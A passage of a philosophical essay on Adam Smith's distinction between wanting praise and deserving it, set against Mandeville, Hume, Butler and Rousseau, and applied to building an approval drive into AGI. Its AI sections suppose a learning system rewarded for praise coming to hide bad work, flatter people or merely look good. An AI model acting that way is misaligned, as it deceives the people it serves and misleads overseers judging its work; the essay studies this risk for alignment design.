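# Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it: Adam Smith's distinction, later theories of conscience, and the design of an approval drive for AGI

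## The two desires, and what an approval drive is

The distinction between the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness comes from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), by the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. The love of praise is the desire for other people's approval. The love of praiseworthiness is the desire to deserve that approval, whether or not anyone gives it. Smith opens his chapter on the subject by writing, "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely," where "lovely" means fit to be loved.

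Smith's distinction belongs to moral psychology, but it has recently become a design problem too. A few researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn to do most of what people can do, have begun to ask whether engineers could build one that cares about human approval. If they could, it would matter a great deal whether the machine wanted praise or wanted to deserve it.

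Suppose a joiner fits a kitchen and hangs one of the wall cabinets on a bad fixing, which will probably hold for a couple of years. He hides the fixing behind a panel, and the customer tells him the kitchen is the best work anyone has done in her house. If he wants only praise, he has it, and his one remaining concern is that she might find the fixing. But if he wants to deserve praise, her compliment makes things worse, because she is praising him for sound work that he didn't do.

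The work may be sound or unsound, and she may or may not praise it, which gives four cases. Most people have both desires to some degree, but the table gives one to each of two imaginary joiners.

| Case | A joiner who loves only praise | A joiner who loves only praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work, and she praises it | Content. Wants more praise. | Content with the work. Takes her praise as confirmation. |
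| Bad work, and she praises it | Content. Wants the panel to stay shut. | Ashamed. Wants to redo the fixing, or to tell her. |
| Sound work, and she says nothing | Disappointed. Wants her to notice. | Content. Needs nothing further from her. |
| Bad work, and she says nothing | Disappointed. Wants praise by the cheapest route, whether better work or a better show. | Ashamed. Wants to redo the work even if she would never know. |

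The two men behave the same way in the first row and differently in the middle rows. In the last row they may behave the same way for a while, since doing the job properly is one way to win praise, but only the man who wants praise would be satisfied with a more lenient panel.

Smith gives two examples of praise without merit: a woman complimented on a complexion she painted on, and a liar who entertains company with adventures he never had. Someone who praises us for what we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and Smith calls enjoying such applause vanity. His example of merit without praise is someone who has behaved well and knows that nobody will ever hear of it, but is still satisfied with his conduct because he sees himself as others would if they were better informed. Smith argues that this is less strange than it sounds, because men have thrown away their lives for fame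 they could never live to enjoy, and approval that comes only after death is not so different from approval that would come if the facts were known. His examples of unnoticed guilt are criminals who were never suspected but confessed because they found their own horror harder to bear than the punishment.

The table is too simple in one respect, because a person who has done well may be met with blame, which is worse than silence. Smith's example is Jean Calas, a Protestant of Toulouse executed in 1762 for the murder of his son, a crime he had not committed. Smith thinks a wise man gets no pleasure from false praise but can be badly hurt by a false accusation. This is partly because pain is generally sharper than the matching pleasure, and partly because false blame is harder to correct, since everyone believes a man who turns down credit that isn't his but may not believe one who denies a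 crime. So the love of praiseworthiness does not make people indifferent to what others think, even when they are sure they have acted well.

### The book and its editions

Smith first published the book in 1759, but much of what people now quote from it on this subject was written about thirty years later. He revised it for the second edition in 1761, made only small changes in the next three (1767, 1774 and 1781), and rewrote it heavily for the sixth, which came out in 1790, shortly before he died. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the book for the Glasgow edition of Smith's works, traced which sentences date from which year. Of the thirty-five paragraphs in the chapter on praise and praiseworthiness, thirty were wholly new in 1790.

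The older paragraphs already include the painted complexion and the man content with merit that nobody sees, but in the first edition of 1759 Smith names only one desire, for the esteem of the people one lives with. He adds that nothing can fully satisfy it except becoming a proper object of that esteem. Deserving praise is thus a condition for enjoying it in the first edition, and becomes something people want in its own right only in the 1790 edition.

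The pressure for the change seems to have come early, from Sir Gilbert Elliot, a fellow Scot who wrote to Smith about the first edition. His letter is lost, but Raphael and Macfie reconstruct the objection from Smith's reply: if conscience reflects social attitudes, how can it differ from popular opinion, or be better than it? AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020) finds both desires already at work in the passages to which Smith directed Elliot. The theme is there, but in 1761 Smith still wrote that conscience gets much of its authority from the public whose judgments it often overturns. In 1790 he replaced this with the claim that the judgment of real onlookers rests on the desire for actual praise, while the judgment of conscience rests on a different principle, the desire for praiseworthiness. AdamSmithWorks reads the late changes as a continuation of the argument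 with Elliot, an attempt to keep a social account of how people acquire morals without reducing virtue to whatever the crowd likes.

### Sympathy, and how approval comes out of it

Elliot's worry is reasonable because Smith does base approval on something social, which he calls sympathy. He uses the word to mean fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment. A spectator has no direct access to what another person feels, so he has to imagine being in that person's situation, which produces a fainter version of the feeling. A crowd watching a man on a slack rope, for example, will twist and balance as he does.

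The spectator's feeling comes mostly from the situation and only a little from seeing the other person's emotion. Someone who sees a man in a rage without knowing what provoked him tends to side with the people he is shouting at. People also blush for a rude guest, even when the guest feels no embarrassment.

The spectator judges another person's feeling by imagining the situation and comparing what he would feel in it with what the other person shows. If the two agree, the other person's feeling seems to him suited to its cause, and for Smith, noticing this agreement is the same thing as approving. If they disagree, he disapproves. A man who roars with laughter at a joke that only makes his friend smile loses a little of his friend's approval, because the friend can't share that much amusement.

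David Hume, the philosopher and a friend of Smith's, objected to Smith's claim that sympathy always pleases. Sympathy with grief is painful, Hume argued, and if all sympathy were pleasant, a hospital would be better entertainment than a ball. Smith answered in the second edition by distinguishing two feelings. The spectator's share in the other person's passion may be pleasant or painful, depending on the passion. His awareness that the two of them feel alike is always pleasant, and approval consists in this second feeling. This also explains why people want approval. Smith holds that nothing pleases them more than finding that others share their feelings. A man is mortified as soon as his joke falls flat, and Smith thinks the pleasure of shared feeling likewise comes too quickly, and on occasions too trivial, to depend on calculating who might be useful.

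Approval can therefore also be mistaken. A spectator who pictures the wrong situation, because someone has put a panel over the fixing, will approve of something that did not happen. "Deserved" approval can then be defined fairly precisely as the approval that spectators would give if they knew the circumstances. People can apply that test to themselves by taking the view of what Smith calls the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in them. Knowledge and impartiality may not be enough, however, because a spectator with both could still have poor standards for judging a kitchen.

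Smith says nature gave people an original desire to please others and an original aversion to offending them. Alone, this would only have made them wish to appear fit for society, leading them to fake virtue and hide vice. They also needed the desire to deserve approval, which made them anxious to be really fit.

### Rewards, learned desires and machines

The original desire to please is an example of an approval drive, a built-in tendency to find other people's approval rewarding and their disapproval unpleasant. "Rewarding" has a technical sense here, from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. The system's reward function scores what happens or what the system is thinking, and so shapes what the system comes to want. For a program learning chess, the function might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In an animal, eating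 when hungry scores well and injury scores badly.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, describes a theory of the human brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that direct the learning. The theory is only a proposal as neuroscience, but it is useful for thinking about the problem because it separates the reward from the desire that someone learns from it, which people often conflate.

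A simple textbook learning rule makes the difference plain. Let V stand for how attractive some act has become to the learner, and r for the reward that has just followed it. After each occasion the learner adjusts V by a fraction α of the gap between them:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose that each time a child shares her toys, her mother's visible pleasure counts as a reward of 1. If α is 0.1 and V starts at zero, V reaches 0.1 after the first time and about 0.65 after the tenth. By then the child is inclined to share before her mother reacts, and this inclination is the learned desire. It grew out of the reward but is now separate from it, and it can operate when her mother is out of the room.

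It will not do so forever, though, because if the reward drops to zero and the learning continues, ten more occasions bring V down to about 0.23. This rule is far cruder than a brain or a modern AI system. Real learners generalize from one situation to another, and many AI systems stop learning once their training ends. But the rule does show why we need to explain the joiner who has made sound fixings behind panels for forty years without praise. Either something else has kept rewarding him, or what he learned now persists without reward, or praise was never its only source.

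A second difficulty concerns what the learner picks up, not how long it lasts. If a learning machine took the joiner's place and was rewarded whenever the customer praised the kitchen, sound fixings would bring praise, but so would bad fixings hidden behind handsome panels and, with some customers, flattery. The rewards alone do not determine which of these the machine will come to want. That depends on what it happened to try, what it could notice, and what took the least effort. Smith warned that in people, too, the desire for approval, left to itself, leads to the appearance of virtue.

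Giving an AGI an approval drive would mean adding a term to its reward function that rises when people approve of the AGI and falls when they disapprove. Someone would have to decide whose approval counts and what the system should treat as evidence of it, such as a smile, a rating, or its own guess at what a person would think. Byrnes suspects that the human version, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to imagined approval as well as real approval. In a discussion under *Social drives 2*, he gives the example of Carol, who deeply admires Doris and finds it rewarding to do whatever Doris likes, whether that is being honest or wearing baggy jeans. What the drive rewards depends on whom the person admires, so it has no moral content of its own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers how to use something like these human instincts in an AGI, and cautions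 that his ideas still need a great deal of scrutiny.

A drive that begins by seeking actual approval may never come to seek deserved approval, and the system may learn only to look good. Or the drive may come to seek deserved approval but later return to seeking actual approval, once the system finds that looking good is easier. Smith held that the love of praiseworthiness is "by no means derived altogether from the love of praise". If he was right, a machine with only an approval drive would lack an ingredient that people have.

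## Mandeville's claim that virtue is pride fed by flattery

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, thought that people who seem to want to deserve praise really want praise or a private substitute for it. Sivertsen (2017), in *Love Redirected*, identifies him as Smith's main target among the writers who traced morality to selfishness. Mandeville first made his name with a poem about a beehive that thrives on its bees' vices and loses its greatness once they turn honest. In 1714, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he reprinted the poem in *The Fable of the Bees, or Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, with explanatory remarks and an essay, "An Enquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue". The essay takes up fewer than twenty of the book's pages.

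### How lawgivers paid for self-denial

Mandeville begins with the claim that human beings follow their appetites and that no other animal is worse at living in large numbers without a government. Force can subdue them but can't make them cooperative. Anyone who wanted to found a society therefore had to persuade people to put the public good ahead of their own desires, and people won't do that without a reward. Since the lawgivers could not give a real reward for every act of self-denial, they invented an imaginary one that took nothing from anyone.

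Mandeville's lawgivers had noticed that everyone enjoys praise and no one bears contempt patiently. So they began by praising the whole species for its reason and its superiority to other animals. Having won their listeners' goodwill, they taught that honour was the highest good and shame the worst evil, and asked whether such noble creatures ought to be ruled by appetites they shared with brutes. They admitted that the appetites were hard to resist, but said this made conquering them all the more glorious.

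Mandeville says the lawgivers next divided mankind into two classes. The lower class consisted of people who chased immediate pleasure, cared for nothing else, and differed from animals only in shape. The higher class consisted of people who mastered their passions and worked for the public good. Pride led the boldest and most resolute to put up with great hardship for the pleasure of counting themselves in the higher class. The rest went on as before, but pride made them ashamed to admit it, so they praised self-denial as loudly as anyone. The most selfish had an extra reason to praise it, because other people's restraint left more for them.

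In Mandeville's account, everyone eventually agreed to use "vice" for gratifying an appetite without regard to the public. They used "virtue" for acting against natural impulses in order to benefit others or conquer one's own passions, from a rational ambition to be good. He calls the moral virtues "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

Mandeville says anyone can see flattery used this way in a nursery. A small girl attempts a curtsy, and her nurse declares that she does it better than her sister Molly. Molly, who is four years older and curtsies very well, nearly cries at the injustice until someone whispers that it is only to please the baby. Proud to be in on the secret, she joins in the praise. Molly has been flattered too, but in a way that suits her age. Mandeville thinks adults also need flattery that suits them, since they see through personal compliments but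 happily accept praise of their town or profession and quietly take their share. A man who fears that someone is about to cheat him may first praise the honesty of that person's family, since the other may then deal honestly to keep his good opinion.

This is weak as history, and Mandeville claims only that it might have happened this way. In the second part of the *Fable*, published in 1729, he argues that good manners develop gradually among people who have never considered what manners are for. Similarly, people take a run before a long jump without knowing any mechanics, and generations of ordinary workmen can perfect a warship that none of them could have designed. If morality developed this way too, his theory doesn't need the scheming lawgivers, only people who gain from each other's restraint and praise it.

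### Self-liking, honour and shame

The second part also explains why people want praise so strongly. According to a contributor to the online discussion forum Liberty Matters (2020), Mandeville distinguishes two instincts. Self-love is the instinct for self-preservation, which makes a creature look for food and shelter. Self-liking makes it value itself above its real worth. Mandeville adds that humans suspect they overvalue themselves, and want other people's approval because it eases this doubt.

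Smith treats the desire to please others as original, while Mandeville derives it from each person's need for support in an inflated view of himself. Robin Douglass, in a paper on Mandeville's account of pride, distinguishes the desire for respect, which equal standing can satisfy, from the desire for esteem, which is fully satisfied only by being recognised as superior in some way. Mandeville's pride is mostly a desire for esteem, so it made sense for the lawgivers to offer people a higher rank.

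In the first part of the *Fable*, Mandeville defines honour as nothing more than the good opinion of others. A sovereign can confer it on anyone, deserving or not, as he stamps a coin. Even soldiers dragged to war and beaten into fighting want to be admired for their courage afterwards. Mandeville says that if people's reason were as strong as their pride, they could never enjoy praise they knew they had not earned. So he recognised the difference between praise and merit, but thought it did little to spoil people's enjoyment of unearned praise.

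Mandeville's definition of shame is more demanding. He calls it a sorrowful reflection on our own unworthiness, which comes from fearing that others deservedly despise us, or "might, if they knew all". His example is a modest young woman who overhears indecent talk in the next room. If she is sure no one knows she is there, she listens without blushing. But if the talkers mention something she is secretly guilty of, she will probably blush, even though nobody can see her.

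That is surprisingly close to Smith's view. The young woman judges herself by what people would think if they were better informed, and the definition requires that their contempt be deserved. Mandeville gives no matching definition for honour, but it would be pleasure at the thought that others would deservedly admire us if they knew everything. Smith's man who is content with unseen merit has exactly this pleasure. The remaining disagreement is about what "deservedly" means. For Mandeville, people learn what counts as deserving from those who flattered and shamed them, and those teachers had their own interests.

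Mandeville also thinks that society works to keep shame strong. Shame is so unpleasant that children would largely overcome it by adulthood if left alone, so their teachers try to increase it and then offer good behaviour as the only relief. By his account, much of that behaviour consists of hiding one's feelings.

### Good deeds that nobody sees

Mandeville himself raises the obvious objection that some people can't be doing good for applause, because they do it in silence and take great care that those they help never find out who helped them.

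Mandeville first sets aside everyone who acts from pity. He argues that someone who snatches a baby from the edge of a fire has done nothing meritorious, because the rescuer spared himself the pain of watching it fall. He considers pity only another passion, which can corrupt a judge as easily as it can save a child. He then turns to the few who secretly give up something they value, purely from love of goodness. He admits that their idea of virtue is more refined than any he has described so far, but says that even they are rewarded with the pleasure of contemplating their own worth. He thinks this pleasure is as sure a sign of pride as turning pale is of fear.

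This is his strongest argument, because the reward remains even without an audience. It would explain the joiner who has made sound fixings behind panels for forty years without praise. Each time he closes a panel, he enjoys thinking about what sort of joiner he is. Other people's praise once taught him to value that thought, and he can now supply it himself. In *An enquiry into the origin of honour* (1732), Mandeville took the idea further by describing honour as an improvement in the art of flattery, by which man learns to worship himself.

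No conduct could count against Mandeville's theory. If the joiner gave up his whole income to redo a stranger's cabinets in secret, Mandeville would take the sacrifice as evidence of great pride. His comparison with fear also supports the theory less than it seems to. A frightened man turns pale, but he doesn't get frightened in order to turn pale. Likewise, the satisfaction a person feels after a good deed may be a symptom of his motive without being his goal.

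Mandeville also sets a standard for virtue that nobody could meet. If a passion such as pity moves someone to act, the act isn't virtue, and if he acts against his passions, his satisfaction in doing so makes it pride. *Bernard Mandeville as moralist and materialist* (Luban, 2015) places Mandeville among the heirs of the French Augustinians, seventeenth-century religious moralists who saw sociability as a mask for vanity. In that tradition, self-love spoils even the conduct that looks best, which helps explain why Mandeville asks so much of virtue.

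### Hutcheson, Butler and Hume

Francis Hutcheson, who taught Smith at Glasgow, wrote his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) partly against the *Fable*. He argued that if approval were a concealed judgment about our own advantage, we would approve only of what benefits us. Yet we admire generous acts in distant countries and past ages, from which we gain nothing. We despise a traitor who sells his country to us, though we benefit, and we can admire a brave enemy who harms us. Hutcheson concluded that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence directly, much as they take pleasure in beauty.

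These examples are good evidence that people don't calculate their advantage each time they approve of something. But Mandeville can reply that their approval comes from training. A child who has learned at home to admire self-denial will also admire it in an ancient Greek. Hutcheson's examples are also about spectators, and a man may sincerely admire generosity in others but be generous himself only when someone is looking.

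Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, attacked an earlier step, the idea that politicians invented moral distinctions. He argued that politicians could have strengthened moral feelings people already had, but that words like "honourable" and "shameful" would have meant nothing to listeners with no such feelings. Mandeville could answer that pride already made the listeners want to stand above others, so the politicians only had to tell them what counted as high. But people can be told that something ranks high without seeing anything good in it, and Hutcheson's cases suggest that they do see something good in generosity, a response that flattery may have shaped but not created.

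Smith reports that Hutcheson thought even the wish for a good conscience reduced the merit of a kind act. Hutcheson and Mandeville therefore agreed that self-regard spoils virtue, but disagreed about whether anyone is free of it. This made it hard for Hutcheson to defend the secret benefactor, because he would have to concede that any self-satisfaction Mandeville found in the man's motive reduced his merit.

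In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, gave a better answer to the argument from pleasure, aimed at selfish theories in general. He observed that people enjoy getting what they want, but they must want it first. A hungry man enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite for food. Similarly, someone who is pleased to have helped a neighbour must already have cared about the neighbour, or about something else that the help achieved. The pleasure comes from satisfying the desire, so it can't be what the desire was originally for.

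Butler's argument shows that a person who enjoyed doing something did not necessarily do it for the enjoyment. It does not settle what the secret benefactor wanted, because Mandeville can attribute the act to a prior desire to think well of oneself, which a person can also have and then enjoy satisfying. Suppose someone offered the joiner who hid the bad fixing a drug that would make him remember a sound one. If he wants only to think well of himself, he should take it. If he wants to have done sound work, the drug gives him nothing he wants, though even that wish may be self-regarding, meaning that its final object is some state of himself. Butler shows that these desires are different, but not which of them people have.

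Hume took up Butler's point in an essay on the dignity of human nature (1741), writing that he enjoyed doing good to a friend because he loved him, and did not love him for the sake of that enjoyment. He also answered theorists who traced all motives to selfishness. They had noticed that virtuous people like being praised and had inferred that praise was all they wanted. Hume thought vanity deserved gentler treatment than other suspect motives. When we find greed or revenge behind a kind act, we reasonably suspect that it was the whole motive. But loving the fame of good deeds is so close to loving the deeds themselves that the two mix easily, and hardly anyone loves good deeds without also loving the fame to some degree. Hume also thought that what people are vain about reveals something about what they value, as when Nero was vain about driving a chariot and Trajan about governing justly.

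That is a good reason not to dismiss a person's virtue because he enjoys his reputation. But Hume went further and called the love of glory for virtuous deeds a sure proof of the love of virtue, which can't be right. The joiner with the hidden fixing would love to be famous for sound work, but in a town that admired only speed, he would love to be famous for speed instead. A wish for fame is evidence of a love of virtue only if the person would refuse fame for deeds he had not done.

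### Smith's reply

Smith builds his answer in Part VII of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* around that difference. He does not argue about whether generous actions come from self-love in some sense, because he thinks self-love can be a virtuous motive. People admire thrift and hard work even when they know self-interest lies behind them, and they would think a little less of a man who looked after his health only for his family's sake. Smith therefore drops the assumption, shared by Hutcheson and Mandeville, that self-love cannot be virtuous. He sets out to show only that the desire to do what is honourable is not vanity.

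Smith separates three passions. The love of virtue is the same as the love of praiseworthiness. The love of true glory is the desire to win esteem by deserving it. Vanity is the desire for praise on any terms, and Smith finds it both in people who take credit for what they never did and in people with real merit who are never content with quiet respect and always want to hear themselves praised.

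Smith thinks Mandeville's argument is persuasive because neighbouring passions resemble each other. Love of virtue resembles love of true glory, because both aim at really being estimable, and love of true glory resembles vanity, because both aim at getting esteem. A reader who follows these resemblances carelessly will conclude that virtue is vanity. But someone who loves true glory asks only for what he is owed and is easily satisfied, while the vain man is never satisfied and always suspects that others think too little of him, because he secretly knows that he wants more than he deserves. This closely fits what Mandeville calls self-liking, in which people overvalue themselves and suspect that they do. Mandeville described vain people accurately but wrongly assumed that everyone is like them.

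Smith also objects that Mandeville treats a passion as wholly vicious if it is present in any degree. In his remarks on luxury, for instance, Mandeville suggests that even washing a poor woman's smock with cheap soap might once have seemed extravagant. Smith points out that by this standard even wearing a clean shirt is a vice. A moment's satisfaction after a good deed would likewise make the deed an act of pride.

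Still, Smith concedes that Mandeville's system could not have deceived so many people had it not "bordered upon the truth". An entirely false theory of the heavens can be popular for years because nobody can go and look. But someone who explains our own motives is like someone describing the parish we live in, and we would soon notice if nothing he said were true.

Much of Mandeville's claim seems to be true. Praise and shame teach children much of what they come to admire, and many people behave well only while they have an audience. A person's conduct rarely proves that he isn't one of them, and his word doesn't prove it either, since a proud man is inclined to believe the best of himself. But Mandeville's claim that nobody ever wants anything more than praise fails. He reaches it by treating the pleasure of a good conscience as the purpose of acting well, and by defining virtue so strictly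 that no one could have it. Smith's three definitions don't prove the opposite, because Mandeville could accept them all and reply that no one has ever felt the love of virtue. Smith still had to give positive reasons for thinking that people do.

### Rousseau on being and seeming

Smith had also met a gloomier form of Mandeville's psychology in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau distinguished *amour de soi*, a natural concern for one's own preservation, from *amour-propre*, a concern for how one ranks in other people's eyes. Another contributor to Liberty Matters pairs the two with Mandeville's self-love and self-liking. The match is inexact, because Mandeville thought self-liking was an instinct and found traces of it in horses and birds, whereas Rousseau thought *amour-propre* arose only in society. Rousseau also took up Mandeville's admission that pity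 is natural, and argued that all the social virtues Mandeville denied could grow from it. When Smith reviewed the *Discourse* in 1756, he traced its system to the second volume of the *Fable*.

In one of the passages Smith translated for the review, Rousseau describes how being and seeming became different things. He argued that once people's standing depended on their talents and merits, they had to have these qualities or pretend to have them, and pretending was often easier. Sivertsen reports the Smith scholar Ryan Patrick Hanley's view that Smith saw the same danger in commercial society, where people get ahead by being recognised, whether or not they have earned it.

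Mandeville was not much troubled by this, because pretended virtue can keep the peace and polish manners about as well as real virtue. But pretended virtue doesn't help the joiner's customer, who has a badly fixed cabinet on her wall and no reason to look behind the panel.

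## Smith's case that wanting to deserve praise is a separate desire

Smith's positive arguments are in Part III, chapter 2 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In *Smith and Rousseau, after Hume and Mandeville*, Sagar argues that Smith first drew the distinction between praise and praiseworthiness against Mandeville. Smith does complain in this chapter of "splenetic philosophers" who attribute every good action to vanity. He doesn't number his arguments, but five bear on whether people want to deserve praise as well as get it.

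1. People of sound mind get little pleasure from praise that rests on ignorance or mistake. Someone who wanted only praise would enjoy it as much as any other praise.
2. People take satisfaction in good conduct that nobody will ever hear about. Someone who wanted only praise would get nothing from it.
3. Some wrongdoers whom nobody suspects suffer remorse, and a few confess. Someone who feared only blame would keep quiet and sleep well.
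4. Innocent people suffer badly under false blame. Someone who cared only about deserving approval would not, so people must also care about what others actually think.
5. A desire for approval alone would have made people wish only to appear fit for society, so nature must also have given them a desire to deserve approval.

These arguments could support two conclusions. One is that love of praiseworthiness operates separately from love of praise, meaning that it can motivate people when no praise is on offer, or when seeking praise would lead them to act differently. The other is that it has a separate origin and did not grow out of love of praise. The first can be true without the second. A man may start drinking coffee to stay awake, come to like the taste, and end up drinking decaffeinated coffee after dinner. His liking for the taste now operates without the wish to stay awake, but it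 grew out of that wish.

Smith only has to show that the desire to deserve praise operates separately from the desire for praise to answer Mandeville's claim that nobody wants more than praise. Where the desire to deserve praise comes from matters more to anyone who hopes to produce it in a machine that starts with only an approval drive.

### Praise generalized by learning

The opposing view is that love of praiseworthiness has no separate origin and is love of praise generalized by learning. An apprentice joiner whose master praises sound fixings comes to like them, just as a child comes to like sharing when it pleases his mother. The apprentice also learns to imagine what his master would think, and imagining the master's approval pleases him a little too. He eventually cares about fixings that no one will check, though he started with only a liking for praise.

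Suppose the apprentice grows up, botches a fixing, and feels worse when the customer praises it. The learning account predicts this, because he can't help picturing what she would think if she opened the panel. His discomfort shows that his wish to deserve praise can outweigh his pleasure in getting it. It doesn't show whether he was born with that wish or learned it at work, because he would feel the same either way.

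Smith's evidence is also weaker than he suggests, because he mixes claims about what people feel with claims about what they ought to feel. He writes that false praise "should be more mortifying than any censure", yet he admits that experience shows vanity is common. The liar who boasts of invented adventures enjoys the applause because he sees himself as his listeners do, not as they would if they knew the facts. Smith calls such people weak and superficial. If enjoying false praise were enough to make someone weak, no example could count against Smith, just as none could count against Mandeville. But Smith needs to show only that some people want more than praise, whereas Mandeville's claim was about everybody.

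Smith's explanation of why unseen merit is satisfying helps the rival account. The man shares by sympathy in applause that never takes place. He can do this because applause ordinarily follows such conduct, so his imagination connects the two and he has "acquired a habit of conceiving" that applause should follow. A learning theorist would say much the same. Smith's comparison with men who die for fame they will never enjoy doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. It shows that imagined praise can move people strongly, which is consistent with both.

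It might be possible to tell the accounts apart by what happens after praise stops, since a habit built by praise should weaken, while an independent desire could persist. But the joiner's forty years of honest work without praise would not settle which account is right if imagined approval is itself rewarding, as Byrnes suspects.

Remorse is Smith's best evidence that the two desires can operate separately, because a murderer who confesses when nobody suspects him exposes himself to all the blame he had escaped, and to execution. Smith thinks a murderer can still feel horror at his crime when he is sure it will stay secret, and even when he believes no God will punish it.

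The murderer who confesses in Smith's description is still concerned with other people's feelings. He can't stop imagining how they would look at him, even the expression in their eyes, and he confesses in the hope of dying with their forgiveness. A child who has learned that owning up brings affection might grow into such a man. Smith also concedes that common thieves and highwaymen often feel no remorse, and that people who habitually do disgraceful things hardly feel the disgrace. The learning account predicts this for men who grew up among thieves, but a desire that nature gave to everyone could also weaken. We also can't tell how many undetected criminals live contentedly, since we don't hear about the ones who keep quiet.

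Innocent people suffer when they are blamed, which at first looks like evidence against Smith. In his example, executioners had broken Jean Calas, an innocent man, on the wheel and were about to throw him into the fire when a monk urged him to confess to killing his son. "My Father," Calas replied, "can you yourself bring yourself to believe that I am guilty?" Smith thinks Calas minded the disgrace to his memory more than the cruelty of his death, and that an innocent man on the scaffold may often suffer more than a guilty one.

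Part of Smith's explanation is that an accusation makes an innocent man doubt himself. He knows what he has done, but hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of doing, and the trust of friends and neighbours usually quiets that worry. This doesn't fit Calas well, since nothing in his reply suggests that he doubted himself. He seems to have wanted people not to think him a murderer, even though he knew he was innocent. The case therefore shows that people don't want approval merely as a sign of merit. It supports Smith's view that there are two desires by showing that the love of praise is independent, but it doesn't explain where the love of praiseworthiness comes from. Smith adds that when everyone condemns a man, his conscience acquits him only "with fear and hesitation". That is easier to understand if other people's reactions formed his conscience.

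Only the argument about fitness for society deals directly with what nature gave people, but Smith bases it on what society needs, which shows at most that people end up with the desire to deserve praise. They might be born with it, or they might be born with a desire to please and enough imagination for most of them to develop it in childhood, much as children are born able to learn a language but without knowing one. Mandeville would deny that society needs the desire, and even people who wanted only praise would do honest work wherever their neighbours could easily check it. Smith's argument is therefore most convincing for work that is hard to check, such as fixings behind panels.

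### Poets and mathematicians

Smith holds that the less sure we are of our own judgments, the more other people's matter to us. Beauty in poetry is a matter of taste, so a young poet can hardly ever be sure he has achieved it and depends on the opinions of his friends and the public. A mathematician can prove his result, so he needs their approval less. Racine stopped writing for the stage after the cool reception of *Phèdre*, and a foolish parody of two of Thomas Gray's odes is said to have hurt him so much that he never attempted another considerable work. Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, the two greatest mathematicians Smith had known, never seemed uneasy when the public neglected some of their most valuable books.

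Smith is treating praise here as evidence of merit, which should matter more to the poet because he is less sure of his work. Suppose a poet thinks there is an even chance that his play is good, a mathematician is 99 per cent sure of his theorem, and the public judges correctly four times in five. A bad reception should lower the poet's confidence from 50 per cent to 20, but the mathematician's only from 99 to about 96. A good reception should raise the poet's to 80 and hardly change the mathematician's. Someone who wanted only to have done good work would still care about the public's verdict, roughly to the extent that he could learn from it.

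The contrast is therefore some evidence that people want praise as a sign of merit, though Smith makes too much of it. Racine told his son that the most paltry criticism had always pained him more than the highest and most just praise had pleased him. Paltry criticism is poor evidence about merit, so Racine evidently minded criticism for its own sake too. Playwrights also depend on the public for their living, while Simson and Stewart were university professors. Smith also thinks the early neglect of the *Principia* never disturbed Newton's calm. But Newton clearly cared about credit, since he fought Leibniz for years over who had invented the calculus.

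Smith argues that people don't value praise only as evidence of merit, and he illustrates this with a lawsuit. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his case, but the verdict gives him no assurance that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to learn whether he was right, he would never have bribed them. He did so because he also wanted to win. Likewise, if people valued praise only as proof of merit, they would never seek it by unfair means. Yet Racine and Boileau led a literary faction that disparaged their rivals, and Addison led another against Pope. These men presumably wanted both to be good writers and to be applauded.

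None of this shows where the love of praiseworthiness came from. An apprentice who had learned everything from his master's praise would also need that praise most when he was unsure of his work.

### Admiration and "not derived altogether"

The best candidate for a separate origin is emulation, which Smith describes near the start of the chapter, before any of the five arguments. Emulation is his name for the wish to be like people whose character and conduct we admire. Being admired for the same things doesn't satisfy us unless we also believe that we are admirable for them. So we try to look at ourselves as impartial spectators would, and when other people see us the same way, their praise confirms our own opinion.

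From this Smith concludes that the love of praise comes largely from the love of praiseworthiness. The apprentice, for example, admires his master's joints and wants to make equally good ones. He then wants his master's praise in particular, because his master can tell a good joint from a bad one. He would want that praise less if he didn't already want to do good work.

Smith limits the claim to "this case" and adds "at least in a great measure" because he must allow for what he says a few paragraphs later, that nature made approval agreeable to us for its own sake. On his view, people start with some love of praise that doesn't come from the love of praiseworthiness, and acquire more of it because they want to be worthy. Similarly, when he says that love of praiseworthiness is not "derived altogether" from love of praise, he leaves room for love of praise to be part of its source, even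 a large part. He also calls the two desires independent only "in many respects". At most, his wording supports the claim that love of praiseworthiness comes partly from something other than love of praise.

Admiration could be that something if a child can admire a skill or a virtue and work at it without ever having been praised for anything similar. This seems quite possible, since a girl who has watched a juggler may practise alone in her room for weeks. The learning theorist will answer that she saw the crowd clap and wants applause too. Smith could ask whether she would be content with applause if a hidden accomplice were doing the trick, and many children wouldn't be.

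But wanting to deserve approval, unlike wanting to juggle, requires some idea of a judge. Smith holds that someone who grew up alone could no more think about the merit of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. The thought experiment doesn't show which part of social life is necessary, because the solitary man has had neither praise nor anyone to admire. Plausibly, admiration gives people an idea of what they want to be, and other people's reactions teach them to look at themselves and ask whether they are it.

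Mandeville could still reply that flattery taught people what to admire. Smith's argument from emulation doesn't rule this out, because it starts from admiration and doesn't explain how people come to admire one thing and not another. Similarly, in *Morality and Sociability in Commercial Society*, Douglass (2017) thinks Smith only partly freed his picture of commercial society from Mandeville's principles.

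### Hanley, Brubaker and Sivertsen

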